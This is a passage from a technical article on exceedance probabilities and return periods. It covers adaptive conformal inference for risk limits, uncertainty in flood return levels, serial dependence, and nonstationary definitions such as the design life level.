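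Faster adjustment removed most of the clustering but did not bring the exceedance rate down to 1%. A sudden large loss on a quiet day still exceeds a limit based on recent volatility. The GARCH models also overreacted to single large losses, so their limits stayed too high on some later days without preventing the next exceedance. Versions that allowed for more extreme losses improved the rate at some banks but worsened it at others. A supervisor who checked only for clustering would have passed four of the five GARCH benchmarks, although their limits were exceeded about three times as often as they should have been.

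### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal prediction corrects a forecast using its past errors. In its basic form, the forecaster uses the size of those errors to choose a margin, then adds it to each new forecast so that the outcome exceeds the total with probability p. This guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the data would not change their joint probabilities. Time series rarely satisfy this. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) shows that weak dependence reduces the method's coverage by no more than a calculable amount, but strong dependence or a changing distribution can reduce it further.

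Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for changing conditions, adjusts the forecast after every outcome. The forecaster keeps a working probability aₜ, issues the quantile that past errors suggest has exceedance probability aₜ, and then applies the rule

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(p − Iₜ)

Here γ is a small step size. After an exceedance, aₜ falls, which raises the next limit. After a period without an exceedance, aₜ rises slightly, which lowers the limit.

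This rule fixes the long-run exceedance rate whatever the data do. If aₜ falls below 0, the forecaster issues an infinite limit, so no exceedance is possible and aₜ must rise. If it goes above 1, the limit is minus infinity, every outcome is an exceedance, and aₜ must fall. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the changes over n periods with N exceedances gives aₙ₊₁ − a₁ = γ(np − N), and it follows that

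|N/n − p| ≤ [max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ] / (γn)

As n grows, the right side shrinks to zero, so the exceedance rate approaches p. This result requires no assumptions about independence, stationarity or the quality of the original forecast.

The guarantee is weak over the periods that most planners care about. With a₁ = p = 1% and γ = 0.005, the step size that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the number of exceedances is guaranteed only to be within 199 of its expected value. It takes about 80 years of trading days to guarantee a rate within one percentage point of 1%. The actual rate usually comes that close much sooner. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the limit swing more.

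A correct long-run rate also does not rule out clusters. Exceedances on ten consecutive days followed by 990 days without any give a rate of exactly 1%. With the settings above, three exceedances in quick succession lower aₜ from 0.01 to about −0.005, and the limit is then infinite for about 97 days. The rule corrects the count by making exceedances impossible during that time, which does not help a bank that needs a usable limit. Software can cap the limit at the largest past error, but the proof then no longer holds.

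*Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) explains that researchers settle for the long-run rate because the right probability in each period is very difficult to guarantee when data are strongly correlated or their distribution changes. *conformalForecast* (2026), which describes a software package for these methods, warns that exact long-run calibration does not imply the right coverage for each forecast or in every local window. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), does prove bounds on local coverage for a version that adjusts its own step size, but the bounds require the forecast errors to have a fairly smooth distribution.

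### Why a tightly controlled count cannot come from independent exceedances

The number of independent exceedances in n periods has a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). At p = 1%, that is about 10 over 10,000 days and about 1,000 over 100 million days. Adaptive conformal inference with the settings above keeps the count within 199 of its expected value however long it runs, a limit that correct quantile forecasts don't impose. Over a long enough period, the count varies much less than it would if the exceedances were independent, so they must be dependent.

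Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out how much accuracy this control loses when the data are independent and a fixed quantile would be best. They require the error in the exceedance rate after n periods to be at most a constant times n^(−β), so a larger β means tighter control. Learning the right quantile from data already causes the method to disagree with a perfect forecaster about whether an exceedance occurred in a number of periods of order √n.

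If β is at most 1/2, a suitable method can meet the requirement without increasing that order of error. If β is greater than 1/2, the total error must grow at least as fast as n^β, even for a forecaster who knows the true distribution, because the forecaster must repeatedly depart from the correct quantile to keep the count on target. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step has β = 1, the tightest control Gui and colleagues consider. Its limit moves after every outcome, even when nothing about the data has changed. Gui and colleagues reach the best possible rate by using ordinary conformal prediction and intervening only when the count is about to leave its permitted range.

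### Evidence from markets and weather

In their original paper, Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on the volatility of 12 stocks, using 90% prediction intervals and measuring coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. In the four examples shown, coverage stayed within the variation expected if misses were independent. One example was the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis, where a non-adaptive version failed badly. However, average coverage over 500 days can be close to 90% even if the misses cluster within that window.

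In a stricter check, *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (Schmitt, 2026) applied several methods to 1,751 daily returns of a broad US stock index from 2018 to 2024. The table shows the results for 1% limits.

| Forecast | Exceedance rate | Average limit | Kupiec test | Engle–Manganelli test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 1.83% | 3.4% loss | Fails | Fails |
| With the adaptive method | 1.48% | 4.6% loss | Passes | Fails |
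| GARCH | 1.94% | 2.6% loss | Fails | Fails |
| With the adaptive method | 1.14% | 3.3% loss | Passes | Passes |

The adaptive method corrected the number of exceedances for both forecasts, but it corrected their timing only for the GARCH forecast, which already responded to volatility. With historical simulation, the adjusted limit was still exceeded on 2.3% of days in the most volatile fifth. The GARCH version did better on both tests with a lower average limit, so it would also tie up less capital.

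Exceedances are more frequent for 2.5% limits, which gives the tests more data. At this level, the adaptive method failed the Engle–Manganelli test with all three forecasts that Schmitt tried. Only one of the 21 combinations of forecast and correction passed. It paired GARCH with Schmitt's own method, which gives more weight to past errors that are recent or come from similar market conditions. One pass in 21 combinations, on a single index, is weak evidence that this correction would work elsewhere.

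Weather forecasts show the same pattern. Mariya (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*, compared eight ways of putting 90% intervals around temperature forecasts for a global grid, using 1,086 daily forecasts from 2019 to 2021. Methods that calibrated each location separately covered close to 90% of outcomes. Mariya also calculated how often a miss at one location followed a miss there the day before, and compared the result with the same calculation on shuffled days. Misses clustered under all eight methods, including the adaptive one.

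For a small neural network's forecasts, misses clustered more strongly as the lead time increased from six hours to ten days. Overlapping horizons would cause some of this even with perfect forecasts. Feedback also reaches the adaptive method late, because a ten-day forecast can't be checked until ten days later, and by then nine more have been issued with the same fault. But misses also clustered for the European weather centre's much more accurate forecasts, so a poor forecasting model was not the only cause.

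Clustered misses also make the long-run rate harder to verify. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) derives margins of error for the observed coverage of ordinary conformal forecasts when the data are serially dependent. Under very strong long memory, the observed rate may not follow a normal distribution around its true value. An analyst who uses the usual margin of error on such data can mistake ordinary variation for a faulty forecast.

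## What if the exceedance probability is itself uncertain?

The formulas for fixed levels assume that the exceedance probability p is known, but planners have to estimate it, often from a short record. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. Uncertainty about p is therefore epistemic, while uncertainty about which years will bring a flood is aleatory, because it remains even when p is known.

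The unknown exceedance probability p is the same in every period. This makes exceedances dependent from the forecaster's perspective, even if they are independent given p. An exceedance in one period is evidence that p is high, so it raises the forecaster's probability of an exceedance in every other period.

### Two possible values of p

Suppose engineers have two models of a river and consider them equally likely. The chance that a flood will top a certain wall is 0.2% a year under one model and 1.8% under the other. The average, 1%, is the right probability for next year. Such a flood is nine times as likely under the second model, so if one came next year, the engineers would favour that model by nine to one. Their probability for the following year would then be 0.9 × 1.8% + 0.1 × 0.2%, or 1.64%. If instead 100 years passed without a flood over the wall, their probability for the next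 year would be 0.47%.

The mean wait is 500 years if p is 0.2% and 56 years if p is 1.8%. The engineers' expected wait is the average of the two, 278 years, compared with 100 years if they knew that p was 1%. The 100-year risk is 18% under the first model and 84% under the second. The average is 51%, compared with 63% if they knew that p was 1%.

Both gaps follow from Jensen's inequality: the average of an upward-curving function is at least as large as the function of the average. Since 1/p and (1 − p)^n both curve upwards, any uncertainty about p gives

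mean waiting time = E[1/p] ≥ 1/E[p]

horizon risk = 1 − E[(1 − p)^n] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])^n

The expected number of exceedances is n × E[p], so it depends only on the average of p. The engineers should expect one flood over the wall per century whether p is uncertain or known to be 1%, but the chance of three or more is 13.5% if p is uncertain and 7.9% if it is known.

The correlation between exceedances in any two years is less than 0.01, but it can almost triple the expected wait because it does not weaken as the years get further apart. A test for clustering would not detect it in the river's record, because the river has only one value of p and its floods really are independent.

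### A wall as high as the largest flood on record

Suppose the engineers have 99 years of annual flood records and build the wall to the height of the largest flood. If years are independent and conditions stay the same, next year's flood has exactly a 1 in 100 chance of topping the wall, whatever the shape of the distribution. This follows from the same ranking argument used for the 20-month demand forecast.

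The wall survives the next n years if the largest flood of all 99 + n years is among the first 99. Therefore

P(no exceedance in n years) = 99/(99 + n)

| Horizon | Risk with the wall at the record flood | Risk if p is known to be 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9% | 10% |
| 30 years | 23% | 26% |
| 100 years | 50% | 63% |
| 300 years | 75% | 95% |
| 1,000 years | 91% | over 99.99% |

The median wait is 99 years, compared with 69 years for a known p of 1%. The mean wait is infinite, even though a flood over the wall is certain to come eventually. The mean equals the sum of the probabilities of waiting longer than 0, 1, 2 and more years, which is 99/99 + 99/100 + 99/101 + …, and this sum grows without limit. This happens because the record flood may have been so extreme that the next one like it is many thousands of years away.

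The wall's true exceedance probability p is greater than x only if all 99 floods stayed below the level that has exceedance probability x, and the chance of that is (1 − x)^99. There is therefore a 90% chance that the wall's true return period is between 34 and about 1,900 years. "Once in 100 years" accurately describes next year's probability, but this particular wall's true return period could be far from 100 years.

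An infinite mean wait is consistent with Kac's result that the mean recurrence time is the reciprocal of the overall exceedance probability, because recurrence times start from an exceedance, and an exceedance makes high values of p more likely. In the two-model case, the mean time to the next flood after one has topped the wall is 0.9 × 56 + 0.1 × 500, or 100 years. The mean recurrence time is 1/E[p] for any uncertain p above zero, because an exceedance multiplies the weight of each possible value by p, which cancels the 1/p in the mean wait. For the record-height wall, the mean wait for the first flood to top it is infinite, but the mean time from that flood to the next is also 100 years.

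### Inserting a best estimate

To set a 100-year level, engineers usually fit a distribution to the record, treat the best estimates of its parameters as correct, and calculate its 99th percentile. They can instead average the exceedance probability of each level over all plausible parameter values and choose the level where this average is 1%. Flood hydrologists call this the expected probability method, and statisticians call the result a predictive return level.

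Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, measured the bias that results from using best estimates. They simulated 5,000 records of 50 years each from a known distribution and estimated the return levels from each record. They then calculated the true probability that a new value would exceed each estimated level, and averaged these probabilities over the records. The table gives the reciprocals of the averages for the normal distribution and for a heavy-tailed case of the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, the standard model for annual maxima.

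| Intended return period | Achieved, normal distribution | Achieved, GEV distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 40 years | 36 years |
| 100 years | 74 years | 59 years |
| 200 years | 135 years | 89 years |

Setting a level too low raises the exceedance probability more than setting it too high by the same amount lowers it, so errors in the two directions don't cancel out. The table gives reciprocals of average probabilities, so the expected waits are longer than the figures shown.

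The same problem affects the distributor that needed a 342-month level for its three-year lease. Suppose it has 60 independent months of normally distributed demand, with an average of 1,000 units and a standard deviation of 122. Treating these estimates as exact gives a level of 1,335 units, but levels chosen this way have a monthly exceedance probability that averages about 1 in 240. Averaging over the uncertainty in the estimates raises the level to 1,351 units and restores the intended probability of 1 in 342. The correction is only 16 units, but it depends on demand being normally distributed.

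### The case for averaging

Jewson and colleagues want calibrated probabilities, and give the example of a government with 1,000 flood defences, each designed to fail with a probability of 1% a year. The government should be able to plan for an average of ten failures a year. If engineers used best estimates from 50-year records and the GEV results above applied, the average would be about 17.

The example assumes that the defences fail independently. If engineers instead misjudged all of them in the same way, so that p was equally likely to be 0.2% everywhere or 1.8% everywhere, the government would still expect 10 failures a year. The actual average would be either 2 or 18. Averaging over the uncertainty gives the right expected number, but a budget for 10 failures a year would be too small if p were 1.8%.

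Averaging also requires a prior, which weights the possible parameter values before the engineers see the data. For the normal distribution and many others, Jewson and colleagues use a prior derived from the distribution's mathematical symmetries. This prior makes the average exceedance probability exactly right. No such prior exists for the full GEV distribution, but their best substitute greatly reduces the error.

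Other simulations also support averaging. Fawcett and Green (2018) found that the predictive return level performed better than several other summaries of the uncertain level, including its mean, in many cases of practical interest. Fawcett and Walshaw found that using the mean does not give the horizon risk the designer intended.

### The case against averaging

The strongest objection comes from estimating flood damage. Suppose annual floods, measured above some base level, follow an exponential distribution with an unknown mean, and engineers have 20 independent years of data. The best estimate of the 100-year level is 4.6 times the average flood in the record. Averaging over the uncertainty in the mean, with the prior that Jewson and colleagues recommend for this distribution, raises the level to 5.2 times the average.

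The engineers use each method to choose the height of a 100-year wall and to estimate the annual flood risk of a house at the true 100-year level. The correct annual flood probability is 1% in both cases. The table shows averages over all the 20-year records the river could have produced.

| Method | True exceedance probability of the wall | Estimated flood risk of the house |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1.6% | 1.3% |
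| Averaging over uncertainty | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Averaging gives the right risk for the wall but almost doubles the estimated risk for the house. The National Research Council's *Improving American River Flood Frequency Analyses* (1999) explains that this paradox arises because the hydrologist's 100-year level varies with the data, while buildings stand at fixed levels. A 1995 Council report had recommended against using expected probability to estimate damage because it biases the estimate upward.

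Leo Beard, the hydrologist who developed the adjustment, defended it in *Estimating Flood Frequency and Average Annual Damage* (1997). He objected that the Council had simulated samples from a single population with a fixed relationship between flow and damage, and had not studied many places where the floods and that relationship differ.

The Council considered one river and the many records it might produce. Someone who must decide from one record may prefer to start from that record and consider all the rivers that could have produced it. If the prior matches the actual variety of rivers, averaging their exceedance probabilities gives the right flood risk across them. Stedinger's *Expected Probability and Annual Damage Estimators* (1997) describes both methods as theoretically sound answers to different questions. The US Water Resources Council's *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow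 Frequency* (1977) had already called the use of the adjustment "a policy decision".

Jewson and colleagues reject bias as a criterion because calculating it requires the true parameters, which nobody can observe. This is a good argument for judging a flood wall by how often floods top it, but it is less persuasive for an insurer that must set premiums for houses at fixed heights and would overcharge if its prior were wrong.

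### Averaging the right quantity

When p is uncertain, the N-year level obtained by averaging depends on how the level is defined. Engineers can define it as the level with an annual exceedance probability of 1/N, or as the level that has a probability of 1/e, about 37%, of not being exceeded in N years. If p is known, the two definitions agree for large N. Jonathan, Randell and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainties in return values from extreme value analysis of peaks over threshold*, prove that once the parameters are uncertain, the annual definition always gives a level at least as high as the second. This restates the inequality for horizon risk. Uncertainty lowers the N-year risk at the level from the annual definition, so a lower level is enough to reach the risk in the second definition.

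Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan, in *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015), found that an N-year predictive level can be well above the median of the predicted N-year maximum, particularly when the parameters are very uncertain. The forecaster's probability of at least one exceedance in N years is then below 50%, rather than the usual 63%.

Jonathan and colleagues simulated storm waves and estimated 100-year heights from samples of 100 storms. For some realistic tails, the annual predictive height was about 20% too high. When the simulated waves had a firm upper limit, it sometimes exceeded that limit. The second definition gave heights that were too low. Averaging the heights calculated from each set of plausible parameters gave a result within 5% of the true height for most tails.

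These results do not refute Jewson and colleagues. Jonathan and colleagues combined the estimates from 100,000 samples into one predictive distribution and compared its level with the true level. Jewson and colleagues tested a separate level for each sample, which is closer to what an engineer with one record faces.

Jonathan and colleagues conclude that engineers should carry the uncertainty through to the probability that the structure fails, without using return levels as an intermediate step. A planner assessing the risk over a 30-year lease should likewise calculate it for each plausible p and then average the results. Averaging p first gives the correct probability for next year and the correct expected number of exceedances, but it overstates the 30-year risk and understates the expected wait.

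### How dependence shortens a record

For a two-state Markov chain, one can calculate how much less precise serial dependence makes an estimate of p. Let r be the exceedance probability after an exceedance minus the exceedance probability after a quiet period. A long record of n periods then gives about as much information about p as

n × (1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent periods. In the distributor's 240-month record, five of the twelve exceedances came directly before another. A chain with that frequency has r = 0.39, so the 240 months are worth about 106 independent ones. A standard 95% interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, gives a return period between 12 and 35 months if the distributor assumes independence. With 106 effective months and the same 5% rate, the range is 9 to 45 months.

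The loss can be greater for levels calculated from a fitted distribution. If monthly demand follows an AR(1) process with a correlation of 0.75, 60 months of data estimate average demand about as precisely as 9 independent months would, and its variance about as precisely as 17 would. Under long memory, a longer record helps little. If correlations in a standard long-memory model fall with the square root of the time between values, 100 years of data estimate the average as precisely as 10 independent years would, and 400 years only as precisely as 20 would.

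Clustering also changes how many future values should be expected to exceed the largest on record. Suppose annual floods follow the earlier example, in which each value is the larger of two neighbouring independent draws, so very high values come in pairs. If engineers build a wall as high as the largest of 99 such floods, the chance of a higher one next year is about 1%, and the chance of at least one in the next 100 years is 50%, the same as for independent floods. But the wall's long-run exceedance probability averages 2%, so they should expect almost two floods over the wall in the next century, compared with one if floods were independent.

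### A record of more than 90 years

News reports described the floods in north-western Europe in the summer of 2021 as a one-in-400-year event. *Communicating the return period of extremes* (Ragno and AghaKouchak, 2023) proposes reporting such figures with the probability that the available record would contain an event of that size. With 60 independent years of data, the chance of at least one 400-year flood is only 14%. Readers could see from this probability that a return period comes mostly from extrapolation, but not how large the error might be.

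The flood record for the American River, which threatens Sacramento, covers annual flows from 1905 to 1997 and includes some information about earlier floods. *Summary and Recommendations*, in the National Academies' 1999 report, puts the 100-year flood at 185,000 cubic feet per second over three days, with a 90% interval from 131,000 to 257,000. A flow of 185,000 is also inside the 90% intervals for the 50-year and 200-year floods. The committee fixed the skew of the fitted distribution when it calculated these intervals, so the full uncertainty is probably larger.

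This uncertainty mattered because the estimate determined whether building restrictions would apply to parts of Sacramento. The committee found "about equal evidence" that these areas were inside and outside the 100-year floodplain. Wrongly including them would impose unnecessary restrictions, while wrongly excluding them could delay flood protection with catastrophic results. The committee therefore urged the authorities to consider the uncertainty and the unequal consequences of the two errors, not just the best estimate. It was also uneasy about the record itself, because large floods had been much more frequent since 1950 than in the preceding 45 years and it could not predict whether this would continue.

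## What does a return period mean when the risk is changing?

The increase in large floods on the American River after 1950 has two possible explanations. The exceedance probability may have risen permanently, for example because the climate changed. Or it may have stayed the same in the long run while many of the floods clustered in a few wet decades. A return period estimated from the whole record is out of date in the first case but still correct as a long-run average in the second.

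One way to distinguish a changing probability from serial dependence is to check whether a forecaster could know the changes in advance. The distributor that stocks to the 90th percentile in four quiet months and to the 95th in the other eight already knows that the exceedance probability is 10% in the quiet months and 5% in the others. But when a strong October raises the chance of a strong November, a forecaster can't know whether to raise November's probability until October is over.

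Pandey (2024), in *Non-Stationary Structural Reliability Analysis in the Changing Climate*, combines a rising event rate with dependence between events in a model of heavy rain in Toronto, based on a climate model's simulation of the years to 2100 under high emissions. At the starting rate of 0.91 events a year, the expected number over 80 years is 73. A steady rise of 55% in the rate increases this to 92, and adding dependence increases it to 132. The rule that dependence leaves the expected number unchanged doesn't apply here, because every event in Pandey's model permanently raises the rate of later ones, and so raises the probability for each future year. Dependence that only grouped the events would have left the expected number at 92.

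### Formulas for changing probabilities

Let pₜ be the probability of an exceedance in period t, as seen from the start of the plan. The expected number of exceedances is still the sum of these probabilities, and the horizon risk is still 1 minus the product of the terms (1 − pₜ).

Salas and Obeysekera (2014), in *Revisiting the Concepts of Return Period and Risk*, define the return period under changing conditions as the expected waiting time:

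mean waiting time = 1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) + …

The terms are the probabilities of waiting longer than 0, 1, 2, 3 and more periods. The formulas for horizon risk and waiting time multiply probabilities, so they assume that periods are independent once the values of pₜ are known.

Suppose the annual chance that a flood will top a wall rises in equal steps from 1% in the first year to 2% in the fiftieth. The expected number of such floods in 50 years is 0.75, and if the years are independent, the risk of at least one is 53%. At a constant 1%, the figures would be 0.5 and 39%. A constant 1.5% gives almost the same results as the rising probability, because the results over a fixed period depend mostly on the average probability. If floods in different years depend on each other in an unknown way, the expected number is still 0.75, but the risk could be anywhere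 from 2% to 75%.

The mean waiting time also depends on what happens after year 50. It is 60 years if the probability then stays at 2%, 55 years if it keeps rising at the same pace, and 84 years if it drops back to 1%. The 50-year risk is 53% in all three cases, so the difference in waiting time doesn't matter to an owner who plans to demolish the wall in year 50.

The mean gap between successive floods also changes. If floods are becoming more frequent, the mean gap between the first and second is longer than that between the second and third. Pandey therefore considers the mean waiting time from a stated date more useful than the mean gap.

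Seasonal changes are easier to handle because they repeat. If the distributor's four quiet months are consecutive and months are independent, the chance of at least one exceedance in the next four months is 34% at the start of the quiet season and 19% at its end. The mean wait for the next exceedance is 13.9 months from the start of the season and 16.0 months from its end. The mean gap between exceedances is still 15 months, so the return period is still a valid long-run average, but the starting month matters for a short plan.

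### Rival definitions of a 50-year level

When the exceedance probability is constant, a 50-year level has a 2% chance of exceedance each year, one expected exceedance in 50 years, and a mean wait of 50 years until the first exceedance. When the probability has a trend, these three descriptions apply to different levels.

*A brief introduction to the concept of return period for univariate variables* (Vezzoli, Mercogliano and Pecora, 2012) lists three definitions of a T-year level from World Meteorological Organization guidelines. It can be the level whose exceedance probability is 1/T now, never rises above 1/T during a stated period, or averages 1/T over that period. If the period lasts T years, the third definition gives the level with one expected exceedance. A fourth definition uses the expected waiting time.

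The table compares the definitions by applying each to a hypothetical dike from *Design Life Level* (Rootzén and Katz, 2013), assuming that years are independent. The highest water level of each year follows a GEV distribution, and flood heights grow each year by 0.2% of their 2015 values.

| Definition of the 50-year level | Level | Risk of at least one exceedance, 2015–2064 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 2% in 2015 | 5.77 m | 70% |
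| Probability averaging 2% over 2015–2064 (one expected exceedance) | 6.06 m | 64% |
| Expected wait of 50 years, if the trend stops after 2064 | 6.12 m | 62% |
| Expected wait of 50 years, if the trend continues | 6.26 m | 59% |
| Probability never above 2% in 2015–2064 | 6.34 m | 57% |

None of these levels would be acceptable for a dike whose failure would be catastrophic. Rootzén and Katz propose that engineers instead specify the years a structure will be in use and the acceptable risk of an exceedance during that period. The design life level is the level with that probability of being exceeded at least once in the period. For their dike, the level with a 5% risk over 2015–2064 is 11.5 metres. A dike built to serve from 2065 to 2114 would need 12.6 metres for the same risk, so the level depends on the dates of the design life as well as its length.

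If the engineers assumed that the climate of 2015 would continue, they would build the dike to 10.9 metres, and its risk over the 50 years would be about 6.5% instead of 5%. The expected waiting time is much more sensitive to assumptions. For the 11.5-metre level, it is 251 years if the trend continues and 788 years if the trend stops after 2064. This difference comes almost entirely from the years after the dike's working life.

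Rootzén and Katz also object to defining a T-year level by one expected exceedance in T years, because this always implies a risk of about 63% over those years. The objection applies only when the averaging period is as long as the return period. Engineers could choose a level whose annual exceedance probability averages 1 in 975 over the dike's 50-year life. The risk over those 50 years would be 5%, and the level would again be 11.5 metres. The design life level is therefore better mainly because it is clearer. It gives the owner the dates and the risk directly, without a 975-year return period for a structure that will stand for 50 years.

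The risk can also change greatly within the design life, which an average doesn't show. In another of their examples, the chance of an exceptionally mild winter in Fort Collins, Colorado, rises from almost zero in 2021 to 2.1% in 2100. Rootzén and Katz recommend plotting the risk for each year alongside the total. If managers can adjust a structure as conditions change, for example by changing the water level behind a dam, they can also plot how the level with a fixed exceedance probability changes from year to year.

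Statistical uncertainty can easily matter more than the choice of definition. For daily winter rainfall in Manjimup, Western Australia, where extremes have been declining, Rootzén and Katz estimate a design life level of 121 millimetres with a standard error of 36 millimetres. That standard error is about 30% of the estimate, while the highest level in the table is only 10% above the lowest. The standard error also leaves out any error in the assumed shape of the trend. Because a straight line and a curve may fit the past equally well and diverge later, Rootzén and Katz advise engineers to plan from the start for strengthening the structure if necessary.

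### Is stationarity dead?

All of these definitions require a forecast of how the probabilities will change, and hydrologists disagree about when one is justified. In *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) defend the quoted claim, which became a slogan after 2008. They argue that human-caused climate change is altering rainfall, snowpack and evaporation across the world, so planners generally need to consider nonstationary models for this century.

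Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, reply that stationarity is "immortal". Under their strict definition, a process is nonstationary only if its statistics change as a deterministic function of time. Planners can justify a nonstationary model of a growing city's river if they know how the built-up area has changed. If nobody can predict a change, it belongs in the random part of a stationary model, which must then allow for more variation.

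They also object on practical grounds that a trend adds parameters to the model, and estimating them from the same record makes the results less precise. Including the trend can still be worthwhile if it is real, because this removes a bias. If the trend comes from an unreliable projection, the estimate may become both less precise and more biased.

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) argue, much as Volpi and colleagues do, that hydrologists often mistake persistence for a trend and so interpret dependence as nonstationarity. Their companion paper, *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, uses an artificial series that Koutsoyiannis (2011) built from two random parts in *Hurst-Kolmogorov dynamics and uncertainty*. One is a plateau that lasts 50 periods on average before jumping to a new height, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The other is independent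 noise with standard deviation 0.2.

The series averages about 1.8 until period 70 and then jumps to about 3.5. The process is stationary, but anyone who saw only the first 100 values would probably conclude that conditions had changed permanently. The example is unusual, since only about one plateau in 740 from this recipe is that high, but ordinary jumps between plateaus are also large compared with the noise.

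A planner needs to know how long the high values will last. On the plateau at 3.5, the chance of exceeding a level of 3 is 99%, compared with a long-run average of 3%. A forecaster who knows how the series works puts that chance at 39% for 50 periods ahead, 16% for 100 and 5% for 200, while one who believes the shift is permanent puts it at 99% for all three. Their forecasts for the next period are almost identical, so a few more observations would not show who was right.

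Mistaking a plateau for a predictable change also understates the uncertainty of a forecast. Koutsoyiannis calculates that the unexplained variance is 0.04 if the heights of the plateaus are treated as known, but 0.38 if they are random. The same mistake is possible with real records. The flow of the Boeoticos Kephisos, a river that supplies Athens, trended downward until 1987 and then averaged 44% of its earlier level during a seven-year drought. Koutsoyiannis interprets such records as long natural fluctuations, but this one is also compatible with a lasting decline.

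### Why short records cannot easily settle the question

Milly and colleagues concede that rejecting stationarity from observations alone can be "exceedingly difficult" if long-term dependence is possible. Counts of rare floods contain especially little information. In 50 years, the chance of two or more floods over the wall is 9% if the annual probability stays at 1%, and 17% if it rises from 1% to 2% over that time. Observing two or more floods would therefore favour the rising probability by only about two to one.

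Using every year's largest flood helps, but a trend can still be hard to detect. Suppose annual floods follow the Gumbel distribution, a common case of the GEV, and the whole distribution shifts upwards at a steady rate that doubles a 1% exceedance probability in 50 years. If years were independent, a standard test for a linear trend at the 5% level would detect this in about one in five 50-year records. If neighbouring years had a correlation of 0.5 and the analyst correctly allowed for it, the test would detect the trend in about one in ten. An analyst who ignored the correlation would find a trend in about a quarter of long records that had none.

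For this reason, Milly and colleagues rely on physics as well as records. A warmer atmosphere holds more water, and they expect the effects to grow during the decades for which engineers design dams and flood walls. They warn against treating the absence of a detectable trend as evidence that there is none. Their critics advise keeping a stationary model but allowing for more uncertainty in future. Milly and colleagues point out that this is inconsistent, because a future distribution that is wider than the past one has changed, which is nonstationarity by the critics' own definition.

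Part of the dispute is about what "stationarity" refers to. *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity* (Matalas, 2012) argues that almost every time series has a stationary component. Milly and colleagues agree, and explain that they had declared stationarity dead in quantities such as annual streamflow, not in the random component of a model. Both sides accept nonstationary models for well-understood changes such as new dams, and both want long, continuous records.

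They really disagree about climate projections. Koutsoyiannis thinks that climate models cannot provide credible predictions at any scale. Milly and colleagues treat projections as samples of possible futures, with errors that planners must estimate. Persistence is hard to distinguish from a trend, which is a good reason not to extrapolate a trend from a short record. It is a weaker reason to ignore projections based on physics, because even an uncertain projection can change the estimated probability of an exceedance.

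If planners give equal weight to a constant 1% and a rise from 1% to 2%, they should expect 0.625 floods over the wall in 50 years, with a 46% chance of at least one. Evidence from physics or the record would change the weights. As with uncertainty about a constant p, they should calculate the risk for each case before averaging.

### When is 1/p still accurate enough?

Some trends are slow enough to ignore when calculating a return period. Calvani and Perona (2026), in *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends*, consider using 1/pₜ, the reciprocal of the current year's exceedance probability, in place of the full waiting-time formula. They call a process weakly non-stationary if 1/pₜ changes by no more than *a* years from one year to the next, where *a* is a small number the analyst chooses.

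If the return period is now T years and falls by a years every year, the mean waiting time in continuous time is T/(1 + a). The simple formula gives T, which overestimates this mean by a fraction a. Calvani and Perona compared the simple and full formulas for steady trends in the frequency or size of floods. With a = 0.05, the best value they tested, the error was about 5% for all the initial return periods they tried.

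The error is largest at the start and then shrinks. A steady rise in the exceedance probability shortens the return period by less each year, because the same increase is a smaller fraction of a higher probability.

The limit of 0.05 is strict for rare events. Over 50 years, it allows a 100-year flood to become a 97.5-year flood, so the annual probability rises from 1% to only 1.03%. It allows a 10-year flood to become a 7.5-year flood, which raises the probability from 10% to 13%. In the wall example, where the probability doubles from 1% to 2%, the return period initially falls by two years per year, about 40 times the limit. The simple formula gives 100 years at the start, but the mean wait is 60 years if the probability later stays at 2%.

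Calvani and Perona recommend the approximation partly because the full formula is an infinite sum. For a 200-year flood with a slow trend, they find that the first 500 terms give 73% of the answer and the first 1,000 give 97%. A spreadsheet can add that many terms almost instantly, so saving computation doesn't justify the error. Their limit is more useful for checking whether a known trend is too slow to matter.

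They assume that exceedances are independent and that the analyst already knows the trend. The analyst cannot establish from a 50-year record that a trend is within the limit for a 100-year flood, because a standard test would usually miss even a doubling of the probability. The analyst would need other evidence that conditions are changing slowly, such as knowledge of the climate and the river basin.

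## Do people understand return periods?

People can still misread a correctly calculated return period as a timetable. When researchers from the University of California, Berkeley surveyed residents of Stockton, California, 34% said they knew the term "100-year flood" but only 2.6% defined it correctly. Legally Sociable's *The correct interpretation of the concept of a 500 or 1,000 year flood* (2019), a blog post, quotes these figures second-hand. The most common answers were versions of the idea that a major flood comes every 100 years, or that past records show one about every 100 years. The second idea is close to a long-run average, so the 2.6% may partly reflect strict marking.

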